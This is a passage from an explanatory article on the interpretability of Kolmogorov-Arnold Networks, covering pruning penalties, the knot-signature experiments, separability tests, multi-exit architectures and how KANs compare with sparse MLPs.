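α controls the strength of the penalty. The first term is the total magnitude of the layer's edges. The second is an entropy, which is lowest when one edge has all of that magnitude and highest when every edge has an equal share. For example, if four edges each have a magnitude of 0.25, their total is 1 and their entropy is 1.39. If one edge has a magnitude of 1 and the other three have 0, the total is still 1, but the entropy is 0.

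In this example, the first term was not enough on its own. Without the entropy, the trained network contained many duplicate curves, probably because splitting a curve equally across five edges leaves the total magnitude unchanged. Training can also lower the total without removing any curves, by shrinking every curve that enters a layer and steepening the curves after it. This doesn't reduce the entropy, which stays the same when all the magnitudes in a layer shrink by the same factor.

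After training, the software prunes the hidden nodes whose edges have low magnitudes. In the example, this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves three edges. The user recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential, and fixes each edge to the matching function. Training then continues on only the shifts and scales of these functions. If the error drops to the limit of the computer's precision, the formula is right. Here the result was 1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

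The last round of training checks the guesses, because a wrong guess on any edge would normally leave a visible error. The check is weaker when the measurements are noisy, because then even the true formula doesn't fit perfectly.

The procedure isn't fully reliable even on this function, since some random starts gave a pruned network that was larger than necessary. A very coarse grid also made interpretation harder, because each curve could express less and training tended to combine several curves to do one job. The tidiest curves in the language-model audit were on the coarsest grid. If the same thing happens there, some of that tidiness is offset by each job being spread over more edges.

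### What one hidden node shows about knots

The knot network is the best-known product of this approach. Researchers at DeepMind had trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict a knot's signature from 17 measurements, and it was right for 78.0% of test knots. The KAN of shape [17,1,14] has about 200 parameters and was right for 81.6%.

The diagram shows that the prediction depends mostly on μᵣ and slightly on μᵢ and λ. A network that received only these three measurements reached 78.2%, so the other 14 added just 3.4 percentage points. DeepMind's analysis of its own network had ranked μᵢ first, so Liu and colleagues tested the two separately and got 65.0% with μᵣ alone and 43.8% with μᵢ alone. They noticed the discrepancy from the diagram, but needed an experiment to support the new ranking.

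A reader also learns that all 17 measurements act through a single score. The model is therefore close to additive and shares the main weakness of additive models, which is that no measurement can change how another affects the score.

The mathematicians' expression λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²) doesn't have that form. Take λ = 10. If μᵢ is 1, raising μᵣ from 1 to 2 lowers the expression from 5 to 4. If μᵢ is 3, the same step raises it from 1 to about 1.5. In a network with one hidden node, the step changes the node's value by the same amount in both cases, so the value can't fall in one and rise in the other as the expression does. The symbolic formulas Liu and colleagues extracted from their networks also support this. The formula from shape [3,1,1] gave the right signature for 71.9% of test knots, compared with 84.0% for the one from [3,2,1] and 83.1% for the mathematicians' expression.

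Another set of knot networks gave a cleaner reading. Liu and colleagues trained 200 KANs of shape [18,1,1] to distinguish real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each measurement among the knots. The aim was to find relations that real knots obey. In one group of these networks, three edges carried logarithms, which amounted to

−log V + log μᵣ + log λ = 0

where V is a quantity called the cusp volume. So V = μᵣλ. Here the curves gave an exact law, because a product of positive quantities needs only one hidden node. The law is true by definition, though, and the other relations they found were also known already. They say plainly that the method had not yet discovered anything new.

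### Finding the structure before reading the curves

*KAN 2.0* broadens its authors' earlier definition of interpretability, which it calls "somewhat narrow" because it required a formula. In chemistry or biology, it may be enough to know which inputs matter and which of them work together. This helps answer the objection that nobody can read every edge, since either fact might be recoverable even from a network with too many curves to study.

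To find the inputs that matter, the software scores them by working backwards from the output, and the user drops the low scorers. One example has 100 inputs, with the target

y = x₀² + x₁²/2 + x₂²/4 + …

and the software keeps the first five. If the inputs vary independently over the same range, the 95 discarded ones account for only about 0.1% of the variance in y.

Other tests look for groups of inputs. If f is a sum of a function of x and a function of y, its mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. If f is a product of two such functions, the same is true of log |f|. A looser form is

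f(x, y) = F(g(x) + h(y))

where the ratio of the two slopes, (∂f/∂x)/(∂f/∂y), must equal g′(x)/h′(y), a function of x times a function of y. The knot expression fails this test for μᵣ and μᵢ. The ratio of its slopes is (μᵣ² − μᵢ²)/(2μᵣμᵢ), which is zero when both are 1 but not when either one changes to 2. A product can't behave that way, so no smooth curves would let a network with a single hidden node compute the expression exactly.

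The software applies such tests repeatedly to larger groups of inputs and draws a tree that shows which inputs combine first. A user can then train a second KAN with that structure built in. For the formula qvB/m, the tree from a large KAN showed that each input contributes a separate factor, and the second KAN was simple enough to turn into a formula.

These tests use only the network's outputs and their derivatives, so they work on any smooth model. *KAN 2.0* also applies them to MLPs, and in two simple cases both kinds of network produced the correct tree after enough training. The tree is therefore a poor argument for readable edges, even if it is useful to scientists.

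The trees can also be wrong. For sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), both networks first produced a tree with all three inputs as separate factors, and only later grouped x₂ with x₃. Someone who stopped training early would have seen a structure simpler than the true one. Results can also depend on the random start and on the threshold for counting a derivative as zero. Second derivatives are sensitive to small changes in the function. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(100x) changes a function's value by at most 0.01 but its second derivative by as much as 100.

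### Networks with several exits

A reader also wants as few layers as possible, but the right number is hard to guess. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, give every layer its own set of edges to the output, called an exit. Exit 0 connects the inputs directly to the output, so it is an additive model. Exit 1 uses one hidden layer, and so on. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors at all the exits. Afterwards, the user can keep the most accurate exit and remove the layers beyond it.

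In a network of shape [2,3,2,1] fitted to sin(2πx₁²) · sin(4πx₂²), exit 0 failed because it is additive and no additive model can represent this product. Exit 1 was the most accurate, with an error of 0.0045 using nine edges, and the last exit had an error of 0.007. An ordinary KAN of the same shape used 14 edges and had an error of 0.0232, about five times that of exit 1.

The multi-exit network had a lower error than the ordinary one on nine of ten physics formulas, and on five of the ten its best exit was not the last. The comparison somewhat favours the multi-exit network, because Bagrow and Bongard report the smallest test error among its three active exits, so it has three chances at a low error while the ordinary network has one.

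They also tried three real datasets that they later used to test S2KAN. The table also includes the ordinary KANs from that later study, each with one hidden layer of five nodes.

| Test R² | Wing-section noise | Power plant output | Superconductor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN with no hidden nodes | 0.421 | 0.934 | 0.658 |
| Best multi-exit KAN with fixed exit weights | 0.465 | 0.935 | 0.698 |
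| Ordinary KAN in the S2KAN study | 0.911 | 0.932 | 0.696 |

On real measurements from the power plant, the sum of four curves predicts output about as well as anything larger, and anyone can read that model completely. The superconductor data need a hidden layer, which improves the fit modestly.

An early exit can perform best because the deeper layers trained badly, and the readable model then gives a false impression of the problem. The wing-section result illustrates this risk. Exit 0 performed best, which suggests that the noise is a simple sum of effects, and when Bagrow and Bongard learned the exit weights during training, all the weight went to exit 0 too. But in the later study, which used a different training set-up, a model with one hidden layer explained about twice as much of the variance.

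Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, combine exits with gates that switch off individual edges during training. With n training examples, each open gate adds log(n)/n to the loss, and the penalty for an exit includes all the layers before it. They also add shortcuts from earlier layers to later ones, and test all eight combinations of exits, gates and shortcuts. They report that removing edges alone was not enough, but adding a way to choose the depth gave much smaller models with similar or better accuracy.

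### When the target has no short form

All of this works only if the target has a sparse compositional form, meaning that a few one-variable functions, added and nested, approximate it closely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have such a structure. The knot law V = μᵣλ and division both have this form, but nobody knows whether the rule that maps a photograph to its label does.

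Even if a small network can represent a good solution, training must also find it. In one physics problem, Liu and colleagues wanted the boundary between electron states that spread through a model material and states confined to part of it. A KAN of shape [4,2,1,1], with 11 edges, classified only about 75% of states correctly. A KAN of shape [4,3,1,1], with 16 edges, reached 98.4%, and its accuracy was still 97.7% after it was pruned to [4,2,1,1]. The smaller shape could therefore represent a good solution, but training found one only by starting with the wider network. The smaller network might also have succeeded with another random start.

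On the same problem, automatically replacing the curves with textbook functions gave an accuracy of 97.1%, but produced a complicated formula of nested sines, arctangents and exponentials. Restricting every curve to a straight line or a parabola made the formula shorter but lowered the accuracy to 95.4%. The true boundary, which is a short equation, scores 98.6%.

Small networks can also be less precise on smooth mathematical functions. For one of the Bessel functions, which describe waves in round objects, a KAN with three edges had an error of 0.0049. With six edges, the error was 0.000025, almost 200 times smaller. Whether the three-edge version is accurate enough depends on its use.

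However, a smaller network can be more accurate. On exp(sin(πx) + y²), the [2,1,1] network had a lower test error than the [2,5,1] network because it had the right structure and fewer parameters to overfit with. Pruning stops improving accuracy and starts to harm it once it removes parts needed to represent the target function.

Image and language tasks appear to be mostly of the second kind. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed other groups' comparisons that matched KANs and MLPs on parameter count or computation. They conclude that KANs outperform MLPs only in symbolic regression (recovering formulas from data) and do worse on standard machine-learning, vision and language benchmarks. KANs were also between 1.36 and 100 times slower. The abstract of *Understanding the Limitations of B-Spline KANs* (2024 workshop paper) likewise reports that KANs need more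 computation and perform worse on real-world tasks, but it gives no figures.

Hou and colleagues attribute the pattern to smoothness. Splines suit smooth functions, whereas photographs have sharp edges and text consists of discrete symbols. They are interpreting other people's results and did not test this explanation. They also list medical image segmentation as an area where KANs do well.

The review is about accuracy, but it also matters for readability. KANs do best on tasks where a short formula exists, and those are also the tasks where pruning can leave a readable graph. On other tasks, a user would start with a less accurate network and then have to remove nearly all of it to make it readable. The audited language model performed almost as well after half its edges were removed, but more than 400,000 edges remained.

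### Learned curves or few connections?

A network with 31 edges is easier to understand than one with thousands, whatever is on the edges. It is therefore unclear how much of the KANs' success comes from learned curves and how much from sparsity.

Soon after the KAN preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach 80% accuracy on the knot problem. The result is unpublished, but Liu and colleagues report it themselves. An MLP that small can have only a handful of hidden neurons, and a person could inspect all of its weights. The difference between the KAN's 200 parameters and the 300,000 in DeepMind's network therefore mostly shows that DeepMind's network was far larger than the problem required. The KAN was still 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the small MLP, and its curves show where a measurement's effect levels off or reverses, which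 a single weight can't show.

Liu and colleagues also tested networks with learned splines on the nodes and ordinary weights on the connections. They found these networks much harder to interpret on the small examples where KANs had been easy to read. They suggest that the weights leave too much freedom for the curves to settle into recognisable shapes. This supports putting the curves on the edges, but the researchers judged readability by looking at the diagrams.

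In *KAN 2.0*, a KAN and an MLP learned the same two tasks. The software then gave each neuron a position and swapped neurons within a layer to shorten the strongest connections, which doesn't change the network's output. In the first task, each of five outputs depended on its own pair of inputs. The swaps made the separate modules visible in both networks, though the KAN's modules were simpler. The second task was to find the majority within each of three groups of three inputs, then the majority of those three results. The grouping was visible in the KAN even before the swaps, but the MLP's overall structure was still unclear after them. The tasks had only ten and nine inputs, so they can't show whether the KAN's advantage lasts in larger networks.

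OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have fixed nonlinearities rather than learned edge functions, so sparsity alone made the parts that handle simple tasks readable. However, sparsity also made the models less capable, and it is unclear how faithfully those parts reflect what the models compute.

| | Many connections | Few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed nonlinearities | Large MLPs: every weight is readable, but the whole is unexplained | Weight-sparse transformers: readable parts for simple tasks |
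| Learned edge functions | The audited language model: every curve is readable, but no behaviour is explained | The division and knot networks: readable as a whole |

Having fewer connections makes more difference in both rows than the choice of nonlinearity makes in either column. The four cells involve different tasks, so this is only a rough guide. The two causes also aren't independent. A learned curve can replace many ReLUs, so a KAN needs very few edges for some smooth problems. A fair test would train sparse KANs and sparse MLPs on the same problems and compare them at equal accuracy.

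Such a test would also need human readers. No published study appears to have measured whether people understand a pruned KAN better than an equally accurate sparse MLP. In the original paper's worked examples, a hypothetical student called Alice prunes the networks and guesses the formulas. The prediction test that Barez and colleagues propose could use real people instead. One group would see the KAN's plots, a second the MLP's weights and a third no explanation, and all three would predict how the output changes when an input changes. Repeating this with networks of 10, 30, 100 and 300 edges would show how quickly any advantage of the plots disappears as the network grows.
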